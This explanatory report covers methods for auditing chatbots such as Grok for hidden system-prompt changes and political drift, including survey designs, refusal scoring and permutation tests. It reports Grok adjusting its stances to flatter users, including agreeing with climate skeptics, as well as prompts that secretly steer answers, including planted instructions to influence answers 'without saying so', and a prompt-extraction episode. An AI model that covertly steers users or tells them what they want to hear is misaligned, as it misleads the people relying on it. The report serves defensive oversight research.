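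Most likely, the same instructions were in force on both April dates and the text of 23 April is a paraphrase. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) gives a Chinese translation of the Grok 3 prompt that xAI published in May, and the prompt's opening follows the second text sentence by sentence. The name of xAI's file includes "0330", probably for 30 March.

The best evidence that a system prompt is genuine is a file from the company or a confirmation like the one Babuschkin gave in February 2025. Without either, the text is unlikely to be invented if several people independently obtain identical wording. But such agreement is weaker evidence once the text is on the web, because a chatbot with search can find it there. Willison ran into this problem in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (July 2025). A user had reported that Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok 4, was hiding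 its instructions. Another user then got it to display what looked like the beginning of them. Willison first added that the apparent secrecy might be a display bug, and then that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through search.

### Is a published text the one in use?

In July 2025, the system prompt xAI published for Grok did not match the one running on X. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, but Simon Willison searched the history of the published prompts and did not find it. The bot on X therefore ran for 16 hours on instructions that readers of the public repository could not have seen. The Future of Life Institute's later description of xAI as regularly releasing the "full text" of its prompts is too generous.

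Willison proposed that xAI have the repository update automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. This would prevent careless omissions, but a company could still deliberately publish one prompt and give the model another. Only someone who can see what the company's servers send to the model could rule that out.

Even an accurate file can produce different prompts for different users. The Grok 3 file that Volcengine translated is a template. The prompt includes a line about searching the web only if search is on, and a passage about remembering past conversations only if memory is on. An auditor needs the user's settings as well as the file to know what prompt Grok received.

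The altered prompt of May 2025 is a harder case because xAI does not appear to have released it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes the company's statement, which only paraphrased the instruction. The repository xAI published in response to the scandal therefore does not show what caused it, and the text that Grok gave Tufekci remains unconfirmed. xAI could resolve this by releasing the altered prompt and its internal record of the edit, which should also show whose account made it.

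### Instructions outside the published prompt

Willison noticed that Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end abusive conversations, but Claude could still explain when it would use the tool. When asked where the rules came from, Claude described extra blocks of instructions added after the core prompt for whichever features are switched on, including memory, web search and file creation. A chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Claude's knowledge of a tool missing from the published text. Willison had also pointed out in 2025 that the archive left out descriptions of tools.

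Instructions for web search matter most for politics because they can affect which sources a chatbot reads before it answers. Leaked prompts can help auditors find these instructions. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, used a leaked copy of a prompt that Anthropic also publishes. A passage that appears only in a leaked copy may be an unpublished instruction, though the leak may also be inaccurate.

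Auditors can also check the length of the input. Convovo found that each API request to Grok 4.7 included about 1,240 tokens that Convovo had not written. xAI's repository has included text that the company adds to API requests, so an auditor could count the tokens in the current file and see how much of the 1,240 they explain. A large remainder would mean that some input was still undisclosed, but the count wouldn't show whether that input concerned politics or the workings of the search tool. For full disclosure, a company would have to publish every block of text it can add and the conditions for adding it.

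A chatbot's answers depend on more than its system prompt. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product. A company that had added a filter to the answers or retrained the model could truthfully say that the prompt had not changed. More system prompts would not reveal this, so an auditor would need the company's records of changes to filters, search and weights for the period in question.

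### Does the model do what the text tells it to?

*SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models from six companies followed published rules of behaviour. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average score of 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 an average of 79% on OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions. These models are old, and the test concerned general rulebooks more than individual lines in a prompt, so the percentages are weak evidence about a chatbot of late 2026. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that a chatbot follows the political rules it is given.

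Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that written instructions do not guarantee how a model behaves. Anthropic calls its political instructions "not a foolproof method", though it thinks they can make a "substantial difference". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so an answer that violates a new rule may come from a model that has not yet been updated to follow it.

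To test whether a change in a system prompt's wording affects a chatbot's answers, an auditor can ask the same model the same questions several times with the old prompt and several times with the new one. The auditor then checks whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Outsiders can approximate this test through an API by supplying a published prompt themselves, although the company may add text of its own. If the prompt is secret, they have to compare the deployed chatbot's answers to the same questions before and after a suspected change, which is possible only if somebody recorded the earlier answers.

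## How can the same survey be put to successive versions?

To test whether a chatbot's politics have changed, an auditor needs a survey with fixed questions and a fixed scoring rule, and at least two versions of the chatbot. The versions can differ in their system prompt or in the underlying model. When New York Times reporters tested Grok in 2025, they kept the same model and used different system prompts. Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, ran the same script on two releases of Grok in 2026.

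### Old prompts on one model

On 2 September 2025 the New York Times published *How Elon Musk is remaking Grok in his image*, by Stuart Thompson and three colleagues. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. They could do this because xAI had been publishing its prompts since May.

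The auditor sends an archived system prompt with each API request, asks every question in a fresh conversation and stores the answers. Alternating two prompts question by question, instead of finishing one set first, makes it less likely that other changes by the company will skew the comparison.

One of the questions was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics". In June it told a user on X that violence from the right "tends to be more deadly", which prompted Musk's complaint about legacy media. With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Grok also put the number of genders at "potentially infinite" on 8 July, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

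The great advantage of this design is that auditors can survey a version after it has been replaced. xAI changed Grok's instructions on 11 July and again on 15 July, so a version could be gone before anyone thought to survey it. If the text was saved, a reporter can still test it in August.

But a re-run can only use prompts that somebody has kept. xAI's public files lacked the instructions that it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July, so even a perfect re-run of that month's published prompts could have missed that behavior. A re-run also pairs an old prompt with whatever model the API offers on the day of the test, which may not be the model that originally used the prompt. xAI, for example, introduced Grok 4 in the middle of the period in question. The Decoder's description of the test as "effectively recreating older behaviors" is therefore too strong.

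The reporters also tried a version sold to businesses, which runs without the instructions xAI gives the public Grok. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the public prompt caused much of the slant. The Decoder calls this version "Unprompted Grok", but xAI can add its own text to API requests, so "without the public prompt" is a safer description.

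### Counting the questions that moved

The newspaper's main result, which FlowingData quotes, was that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third of the questions, most of them about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

Other outlets blurred the second half of this finding. The Decoder wrote that on social topics Grok "still leaned left", and eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) said that answers to social questions "often stay to the left". Both phrases describe the answers' position, whereas the Times reported the direction in which they had moved. On a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), an answer that goes from 8 to 6 has moved left but still leans right. "Stay to the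 left" suggests that xAI's edits had failed to shift the social answers. The Times reported that those answers did shift, in the direction Musk presumably did not want, and quoted the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati as saying, "It's not that easy to control."

Timoneda cites the same study as showing that Grok had become more conservative "on the whole". The published fractions are not enough to establish that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 22 of the 41 answers moved right, 13 moved left and 6 did not move. That fits "more than half" and "about a third". A sign test sets aside the six that stayed put and asks how often 35 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 13, in either direction:

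$$p = 2\sum_{k=22}^{35}\binom{35}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{35} \approx 0.18$$

If each answer that moved were equally likely to go either way, a split this lopsided would still occur about 18% of the time. For a split of 24 to 11, the figure would be 4%. Counts of 26 right, 13 left and 2 unchanged would also fit the newspaper's description and give about 5%. Readers need the exact counts to know which figure applies.

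All 35 movements could be real effects of the prompts even if $p$ is high. The test only checks whether rightward moves outnumber leftward ones by more than luck would explain, and it doesn't account for how far each answer moved. If the 22 answers each moved right by 0.1 points and the 13 each moved left by 0.5, the total would be 2.2 points to the right and 6.5 to the left, so the average would move left even though more answers moved right.

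A reliable tally also requires asking each question several times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. If Grok gives a right-leaning answer to a question half the time under both prompts, an auditor who asks it once under each prompt has a 25% chance of recording a move to the right and a 25% chance of recording a move to the left, even though nothing has changed. With 41 such questions, about ten would seem to have moved right and ten left. An auditor who asks each question twenty times under each prompt can compare the shares of right-leaning answers and see that both are close to half.

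The Times probably did something like this, since eWeek reports that it analysed thousands of responses. If there were, say, five versions of Grok, 2,000 responses would be about ten for each question and version. That would make the shifts on individual questions more credible, but it would not establish the overall direction.

The split by subject is perhaps the more informative finding. If economic answers really moved right while social answers moved left, an overall average would hide much of the change, and calling Grok "more conservative" would describe the change poorly even if the net shift was real. An auditor should choose the subject groups before looking at the answers, because it is easy to find a pattern in 41 results afterwards.

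### One script on two releases

Timoneda compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. The study had a scripted user discuss abortion with Grok first, rather than asking survey questions on their own. The user greeted the chatbot, said they were deciding how to vote, gave their view over several messages and thanked it. Only the view changed between conversations. It had five levels, from wanting abortion banned without exception to wanting it legal without qualification, with an undecided user in the middle. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, whatever Grok replied.

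There were 250 conversations per release, 50 for each kind of user, and each yielded three answers to score, for a total of 750. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted them into refusals and answers that took a position, then scored the positions from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The table gives the share of answers that took a position and their average score, with the number of answers in brackets.

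| User's view | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 (34) | 29% | 4.41 (44) |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 (44) | 15% | 5.05 (22) |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 (10) |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 (20) | 33% | 3.58 (50) |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 (2) | 16% | 0.83 (24) |

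When Grok 3 took a position, it largely told people what they wanted to hear. Strong liberals got an answer close to "legal in all cases", and moderate conservatives got one close to a ban. Grok 4.3 still did this with conservatives, but its answers to strong liberals dropped almost five points, to slightly on the restrictive side of the scale.

Timoneda concludes that the newer release leans significantly more conservative. That is right on average, but nearly all of the rightward movement in what Grok said is in its answers to strong liberals. Moderate liberals got the same average answer as before. Both groups of conservatives got slightly less restrictive answers than Grok 3 had given, though the February figure for strong conservatives is weak evidence because it is based on only two answers.

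The mix of people who got a position from Grok also changed. In February, 78 of the 100 answers that took a position went to liberals. In July, 66 of 150 went to liberals and 74 to conservatives. The two releases also differed in how much pressing it took to get a position. Grok 3 gave one at the first question at most 4% of the time for any group, but at the second press it gave one to 68% of moderate liberals and 56% of strong liberals. Grok 4.3 gave one to 34% of strong liberals at the first question, and by the second press it was giving one to 62% of moderate conservatives.

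This comparison doesn't test the public prompt used on X, because Timoneda accessed both releases through the API. The archived February conversations were collected before the main study and outside its preregistered plan (one filed before data collection). Other releases, including Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, came between the two, and any of them could have introduced the change. The study used each provider's default settings, and Grok 4.3 can run at several levels of reasoning effort, so part of the difference may come from a setting rather than a change in the model's politics.

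### What Grok 4.3 said on other subjects

Timoneda has only the July results for every subject except abortion. These results cannot show a change on their own, but the next auditor can compare new results with them.

Grok adjusted to its user most clearly on climate change. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, it averaged 9.64 when the user said nothing about themselves, 6.78 when the user was a strong skeptic and 8.35 when the user firmly accepted the science. In roughly a quarter of its answers to skeptics, it fully agreed with them, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. On vaccine safety, it averaged 6.98 when users didn't introduce themselves, 5.21 with strong skeptics and 3.71 with moderate ones. Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral stayed near the consensus on climate for every kind of user.

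Grok favoured Catalonia staying in Spain whoever was asking. It always condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. The study also included a question with nothing at stake, about pineapple on pizza, and Grok followed the user's taste more closely than any of the other five systems did.

Grok 4.3 refused 98% of the time when asked about abortion without any introduction. A conventional survey, which asks one bare question per conversation, would therefore have found almost nothing on that subject and missed the difference in how Grok treated liberals and conservatives.

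### How refusals can hide a change

How an auditor scores refusals can determine whether a change shows up. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it gives no view of its own, even if it sets out both sides at length. Giving such answers a 5, the middle of the scale, because they look neutral could hide a change.

If 90 of 100 answers are refusals scored at 5, and the other ten say that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and score 9, the average is 5.4. If those ten answers instead say the opposite and score 1, the average is 4.6. The average moves by less than a point, even though the chatbot has reversed its position in every answer that took one.

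If $r$ is the share of refusals and $m$ is the average of the answers that take a position, the overall average is

$$\bar{x} = 5r + m(1 - r)$$

Grok 3 refused 650 of 750 times, and its other 100 answers averaged 5.74. Grok 4.3 refused 600 times, and its other 150 answers averaged 3.58, a drop of 2.16 points. If refusals are scored as 5, the averages become 5.10 and 4.72, so both releases look centrist and a reader might well conclude that little had changed.

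That second figure also needs care, because it depends on both Grok's answers and the mix of users it answered. If Grok 3 had answered the same mix of liberals and conservatives as Grok 4.3, and its answers to each group had kept their February average, it would have scored about 4.4, against 3.6 for Grok 4.3. These scores leave out the few answers to undecided users. On this rough calculation, more of the fall comes from the change of audience than from the change in the answers.

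Scoring refusals as 5 can make very different chatbots look alike. Google's Gemma refused all 900 of its abortion questions. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and refused everyone else 97% of the time. Both score near the middle of the scale, although only Claude treated users differently according to their politics. GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, so the choice of scoring hardly affects its score.

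Leaving refusals out makes the result less certain, because nobody knows what the chatbot would have said if it had answered. Timoneda tests this by giving every refused answer whichever extreme score would change the result most. In the main July study, Grok 4.3's answers moved 0.73 points toward the user for each step along the five-level range of views. Under the extreme assumption, the true figure could be anything from −2.27 to 2.56. The result holds under a less severe check, which assumes that a user's politics can change the likelihood of an answer in only one direction. An auditor should publish the share of refusals and the average stance side by side for each group of users, so readers can see how many answers each average is based on.

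Insisting on an answer reduces refusals but does not remove them. Convovo's question about the midterms, which Сизов reproduces, included an instruction not to hedge, yet Grok 4.7 failed to name a major-party candidate in more than a quarter of its answers. Pressing also changes what the auditor measures. Grok 3's answers after the second press show what it said to a persistent user, and most users probably stop sooner.

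Very short answers cause a different problem, because two judges may score them differently. After the abortion questions, Timoneda's user asked whether people should have free access to guns, and again pressed for a straight answer. Leaving out refusals, Grok 4.3 gave a bare "Yes" in 35% of its answers to users who had presented themselves as strongly against abortion, and never to those who supported abortion rights. GPT-5.5 scored "Yes" as 0, the most permissive position on guns, while the second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored both "Yes" and "No" as 5. GPT-5.5's scores showed Grok clearly adjusting its answers on guns to the user's view on abortion, but with Claude's scores alone, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The raw answers are better evidence of whether Grok adjusted than either judge's scores, which is a good reason to publish them.

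### Separating the prompt from the model

A company can change its prompt and release a new model in the same month. To find out how much each affected the survey results, an auditor needs four measurements, testing both the old and new prompts on both the old and new models. The invented example below gives the share of answers scored as right-leaning.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
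| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 45% | 65% |

Users see the share rise 25 points, from 40% to 65%. The new prompt adds 15 points on the old model and 20 on the new one. Changing the model adds 5 points under the old prompt and 10 under the new one. The prompt has the larger effect in both cases, but the size of that effect depends on the model, perhaps because the new model follows instructions more closely. An auditor who wants a single figure can average the two estimates for each, which gives 17.5 points to the prompt and 7.5 to the model, but should also publish all four cells.

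In this example, the Times' method would compare the two cells in one row. If the reporters had only the new model, they would find a prompt effect of 20 points but learn nothing about the model's effect. Comparing releases under the old prompt would show the model's 5-point effect but miss the much larger effect of the prompt. An auditor who only surveyed the app before and after both changes would find the full 25-point difference but couldn't tell how much came from the prompt and how much from the model.

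The two real studies can't be combined to fill in such a table for Grok. The Times asked 41 short questions in 2025, and Timoneda held long conversations about abortion in 2026 without any of the public prompts. All four cells need the same questions, settings and scoring. Web search should be off, or the auditor should supply the same pages each time. Otherwise, changes in the news between runs will look like changes in the chatbot.

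### When the old model disappears

Anyone who has saved an old prompt can use it years later. But an old model usually stays on the company's servers, and the company decides when to switch it off. xAI announced in its *Migration Guides* that it would remove Grok 3, Grok 4 and several other releases from the API on 15 May 2026. Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 in July only because the Grok 3 conversations from February had already been saved.

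Since 15 May, xAI has passed requests for Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 without an error message. An auditor who requested "grok-3" in July to compare it with Grok 4.3, and had not read the notice, would have compared Grok 4.3 with itself and probably concluded that Grok's politics had not changed between the two releases. The bill would be one of the few clues, because xAI charges Grok 4.3's prices for these requests.

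Once the old model is retired, outsiders can no longer collect results for the top row of the two-by-two table. They have a result for the old model with the old prompt only if somebody surveyed that combination while it was running. A result for the old model with the new prompt is harder to get, because the new prompt has to exist before the old model is retired. If the company writes the new prompt later, no outsider can ever fill in that cell.

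Sometimes a retired model is still available elsewhere. According to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, its cloud service kept Grok 4 until 15 August, three months longer than xAI did. A more lasting solution is for the company to publish the model's weights so that researchers can run it on their own computers. xAI did this with Grok 2 in August 2025, and The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that research use is free. Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. When asked in February 2026 whether xAI would release it, he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), but xAI does not appear to have done so since. Even with the weights, an auditor could restore only the model, without the search tools and filters that surrounded it on X.

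Auditors of other companies' chatbots face the same difficulty. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment from earlier that year in which a hint in the system prompt led chatbots to recommend expensive sponsored flights. The original covered 23 models, but by May the researchers could access only two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They added ten models with downloadable weights.

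The alternative is to collect answers continuously, before anyone has a particular change to investigate. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a dataset of this kind, built from models' answers during the 2024 American election season, which researchers can search for drift over time. A similar archive for Grok would need the full text and date of every answer, along with the exact questions in the order the auditor asked them. It would also need the system prompt, the precise name of the release, the reasoning level and any search results the model received. Where a company offers dated snapshots, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.5, the auditor should use one, because a company can change a model without changing its name.

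Auditors need the text of the conversations as well as the scores, because the model that judged them may be retired. Timoneda had GPT-5.5 score both the February and the July conversations, so a change of judge cannot explain the difference between them. This was possible because the February conversations had been kept as text. With only an old judge's scores, a later researcher could not tell whether Grok or the scoring had changed.

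The survey costs little to run. Asking 41 questions 20 times in each of the four cells produces 3,280 answers. If each request has 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, the whole table costs about $11 at Grok 4.3's prices, with reasoning switched off. But the auditor has to run it during the weeks or months when the old and new releases are both available, so the questions must be ready before the new release comes out.

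## How can an auditor tell a real change from random variation?

A chatbot's answers vary even when its owner has changed nothing. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured this variation in the consumer apps of Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Every day for 30 days in September and October 2026, five chatbot set-ups scored 40 actions of recent US administrations from −5 (very bad for the country in the long run) to +5 (very good). Vasilyev ran each prompt twice in a row, and the two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. In almost 4% of these pairs, Gemini gave the same action one positive and one negative score. At that rate, one or two of the 40 scores would change sign between two surveys by chance.

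*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* found more variation in older models. When researchers asked the same loaded political question three times, GPT gave different types of answer in 39% of cases and Llama in 77%. An auditor therefore has to know how much answers vary under one system prompt before attributing a different answer to a change in that prompt. The surveys of Grok by the New York Times and Timoneda need this check as much as a single reporter's query does.

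### Why the answers vary

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a model calculates a score for every token it could write next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula, where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature:

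$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the only candidates for the next token are "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" scores one point higher. The model writes "Yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. That token can determine the stance of the whole answer, because the model writes the rest to be consistent with it.

Some APIs let programmers set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, but answers still vary. The provider's computers process many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the tokens' scores. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) found irregular variation in political answers even at temperature zero and without web access, and could not identify the source.

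### The permutation test, step by step

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) presents Prompt Detective, a test designed for a company that suspects another service of running on a copy of its system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes the method and applies it to political and religious steering. An auditor could use the test to compare a chatbot at two dates.

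1. Choose $n$ questions and collect $k$ answers to each at both dates.
2. Run every answer through an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Average all the vectors from the first date to get $\mu_1$, and all those from the second to get $\mu_2$.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge:

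$$s_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert}$$

5. For each question, pool its $2k$ answers and deal them at random into two new groups of $k$. Recalculate the similarity, and repeat the whole reshuffle $N$ times.
6. Count how often a reshuffle gives a similarity $s^*_t$ as low as the real one. That share is the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s^*_t \le s_{\text{obs}}\}$$

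If nothing has changed, the dates on the answers are arbitrary labels, and the gap between the real groups should be similar to the gaps between groups made by shuffling those dates. A p-value below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05, means that chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the real one. The auditor shuffles dates only among answers to the same question, so that both groups always contain the same mix of subjects. Otherwise, one group could end up with most of the answers about abortion and the other with most of those about taxes.

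As a small example, an auditor might ask a chatbot three times in June and three times in July whether a city should cap rent increases. If an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much the answer says about tenants and one for how much it says about owners, the June answers could be (4, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 1), and the July answers (1, 4), (2, 4) and (1, 3). The similarity between the two months' averages is 0.64. Swapping June's (4, 1) with July's (1, 4) raises it to 0.99.

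There are 20 ways to assign six answers to June and July, three to each month. Only the real grouping and the same grouping with the months swapped give a similarity as low as 0.64. The other 18 all give at least 0.92. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even though the June and July answers do not overlap. If a second question showed the same pattern, there would be 400 combined groupings, with only two as extreme, and the p-value would fall to 0.005.

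Real surveys have too many possible groupings to try them all, so a computer tries a random sample of $N$. If none of the sampled groupings is as extreme as the real one, the formula gives $p = 0$, which overstates the evidence. Analysts usually fix this by counting the real grouping as part of the sample, so that $p$ cannot fall below $1/(N+1)$.

### Trying the test on planted instructions

Kröger and Barkett checked the method against instructions they had written. They collected one batch of answers under a neutral system prompt and a second under an altered one. In the controls, both batches used the same prompt. Each experiment used five general questions that GPT-4o had written.

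In the religious experiment, the altered prompt gave the model one of 20 outlooks, such as that of a Christian who believes in "the truth of the Bible". In the subtler conspiracy experiment, the prompt described the model as sympathetic to one of 20 controversies or conspiracy theories, such as Trump's claim that Obama planted a spy in his campaign, and included an instruction to let this influence its answers without saying so. The questions were about subjects such as economic inequality and what schools should teach, and did not mention the theories.

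| Experiment | Model | Altered prompts detected | False alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok 4's own prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

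Altogether, the test caught 444 of 454 alterations and raised five false alarms in 196 controls (2.6%). The conspiracy results are the most impressive because a reader who saw only one of those answers would have had little reason to suspect an instruction. Nine of the ten misses came from the religious experiment, perhaps because an outlook such as "agnostic" hardly changes what these models would say anyway.

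For Grok 4, Kröger and Barkett wrote a conservative Christian version of the long prompt that xAI had published. It told Grok to favour "traditional values" and added similar wording to four existing instructions. They wrote only one such version, so the 37 hits appear to be repeated tests of a single edit. The lack of false alarms in the 13 controls is also weaker evidence than it looks. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce no false alarms in 13 controls about half the time, and even one with a rate of 20% would occasionally produce none.

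That edit was much heavier than some real ones. The February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was one sentence about two men. An auditor who asked five questions about subjects like school history lessons and pandemic rules would probably have missed it, because the answers do not depend on those sources. An auditor has to ask about the subjects an owner might want to influence.

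### A change in wording or a change in politics?

In every control, Kröger and Barkett used an identical prompt for both batches. The results therefore show that the test can distinguish a changed prompt from an unchanged one, but not that it can tell a political edit from a harmless one, such as a new line about image editing. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem and cite Levin and colleagues, who found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift.

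Vasilyev's month of data includes three real changes that illustrate the difference. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. Claude's comments were about 16% longer on those days, but its scores for presidential actions barely changed. A test that compares embeddings might well have detected a change, but it would have been wrong to report it as a shift in Claude's politics.

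Claude Opus 5 did the reverse on five days that month, when its comments stayed the same length but its scores moved toward zero for all four administrations. At the "high" effort setting, it scored 8% of actions as exactly zero on those days, compared with 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. Mistral's comments and scores both changed after the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app. Comments on the actions grew from 31 to 90 characters, and the average distance of a score from zero fell from 3.2 points to 2.5.

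One remedy is to keep the reshuffling but apply it to stance scores instead of embeddings. The auditor scores each answer on a left-right political scale, takes the difference between the two averages and checks how often reshuffling the answers produces a difference at least as large. Unlike cosine similarity, this also gives the direction of the change. But stance scores miss changes in content that embeddings can pick up. If a chatbot kept its stance on rent control but stopped mentioning tenants, its score would stay the same while its embeddings would change. It makes sense to run both tests, and to add controls with harmless edits to show how often each test finds a change after them.

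### Ordinary differences between days

Answers can differ slightly from day to day even when the owner changes nothing. Vasilyev found that scores of the presidential actions from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, most likely because the order of the items in the prompt changed daily. The permutation test assumes that, without a change by the owner, an answer from Monday could just as well have come from Tuesday, so with enough answers even a trivial daily difference becomes statistically significant. An auditor who compares one Monday with one Tuesday may therefore mistake ordinary daily variation for a change by the owner.

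Vasilyev tested whether the difference could be random by reshuffling whole days. Sonnet had six unusual days and 23 ordinary ones, and there are 475,020 ways to pick six days out of 29. Ratings of how contested the proposed reforms were, on a five-point scale, averaged 3.49 on the unusual days and 3.78 on the others. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the possible groupings gave a gap that large.

The Sonnet days were a fair choice because Vasilyev identified them from the cutoff the chatbot stated, not from its scores. With Opus, Vasilyev had noticed the odd days in the scores, so testing those days against the rest would have been circular. Vasilyev instead compared all the days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all the days from then on. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed at the 0.05 level. This is a better test, though Vasilyev presumably chose the date after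 seeing the episode.

Reshuffling days works poorly for short episodes. If an auditor has 30 ordinary days and one suspicious one, the p-value cannot fall below 1/31, or about 0.03, however strange the answers were. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were active for 16 hours. To detect an edit that brief, an auditor needs many answers from that day and a baseline long enough to show how unusual they are.

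### False alarms in continuous monitoring

The more tests an auditor runs, the more likely a false alarm becomes. An auditor who tests 20 topics every week at a significance threshold of 0.05 runs 1,040 tests a year. If the chatbot never changes, about 52 of those tests will still raise an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in any given week is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, if the tests are independent.

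The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/1,040, or about 0.000048, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%. The auditor needs at least 20,799 reshuffles per test, because with fewer the p-value could not get that low. Reshuffling reuses the same answers, so it takes only computing time. But with the stricter threshold, the auditor will miss more real changes unless they also collect more answers.

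Actual projects run far more than 20 tests a week. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues asked models from three companies 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks, or 21,600 combinations of question, company and week. They report a small drift to the right that often coincided with new releases. With this many tests, the answers to individual questions will often change sharply by chance, so a pattern that spans many questions and coincides with known dates is more credible than a sharp change in one question's answers.

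In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe a change that is hard to distinguish from random variation. Their AI Watchman project queries chatbots on hundreds of topics each week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, the project recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion. A week later, refusals were back to normal. OpenAI may have made a change and then reversed it. But testing 200 topics at a significance level of 0.05 would produce about ten false alarms a week even if nothing had changed, and most would also disappear the following week. Metaxa and Engler say that such data cannot prove a causal link.

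In many cases, an auditor can tell a real change from random variation by retesting a flagged topic the same day with fresh answers. If both tests use a threshold of 0.05 and are independent, the 52 false alarms a year fall to between two and three. The retest also needs different baseline answers from the first test, because an unusual baseline sample used in both could trigger both alarms.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every answer. It works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and puts each new question to both the old and the new version. A scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1 for a chosen behaviour, giving $b_t$ and $b'_t$, and the stake changes accordingly:

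$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\phi$ is a betting rule that a small neural network learns from earlier answers, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor is willing to ignore. If the versions differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 can therefore check the results as often as they like without pushing the risk of a false alarm above 5%. With 20 topics, setting the alarm level at 400 for each keeps the combined risk of a false alarm at 5%.

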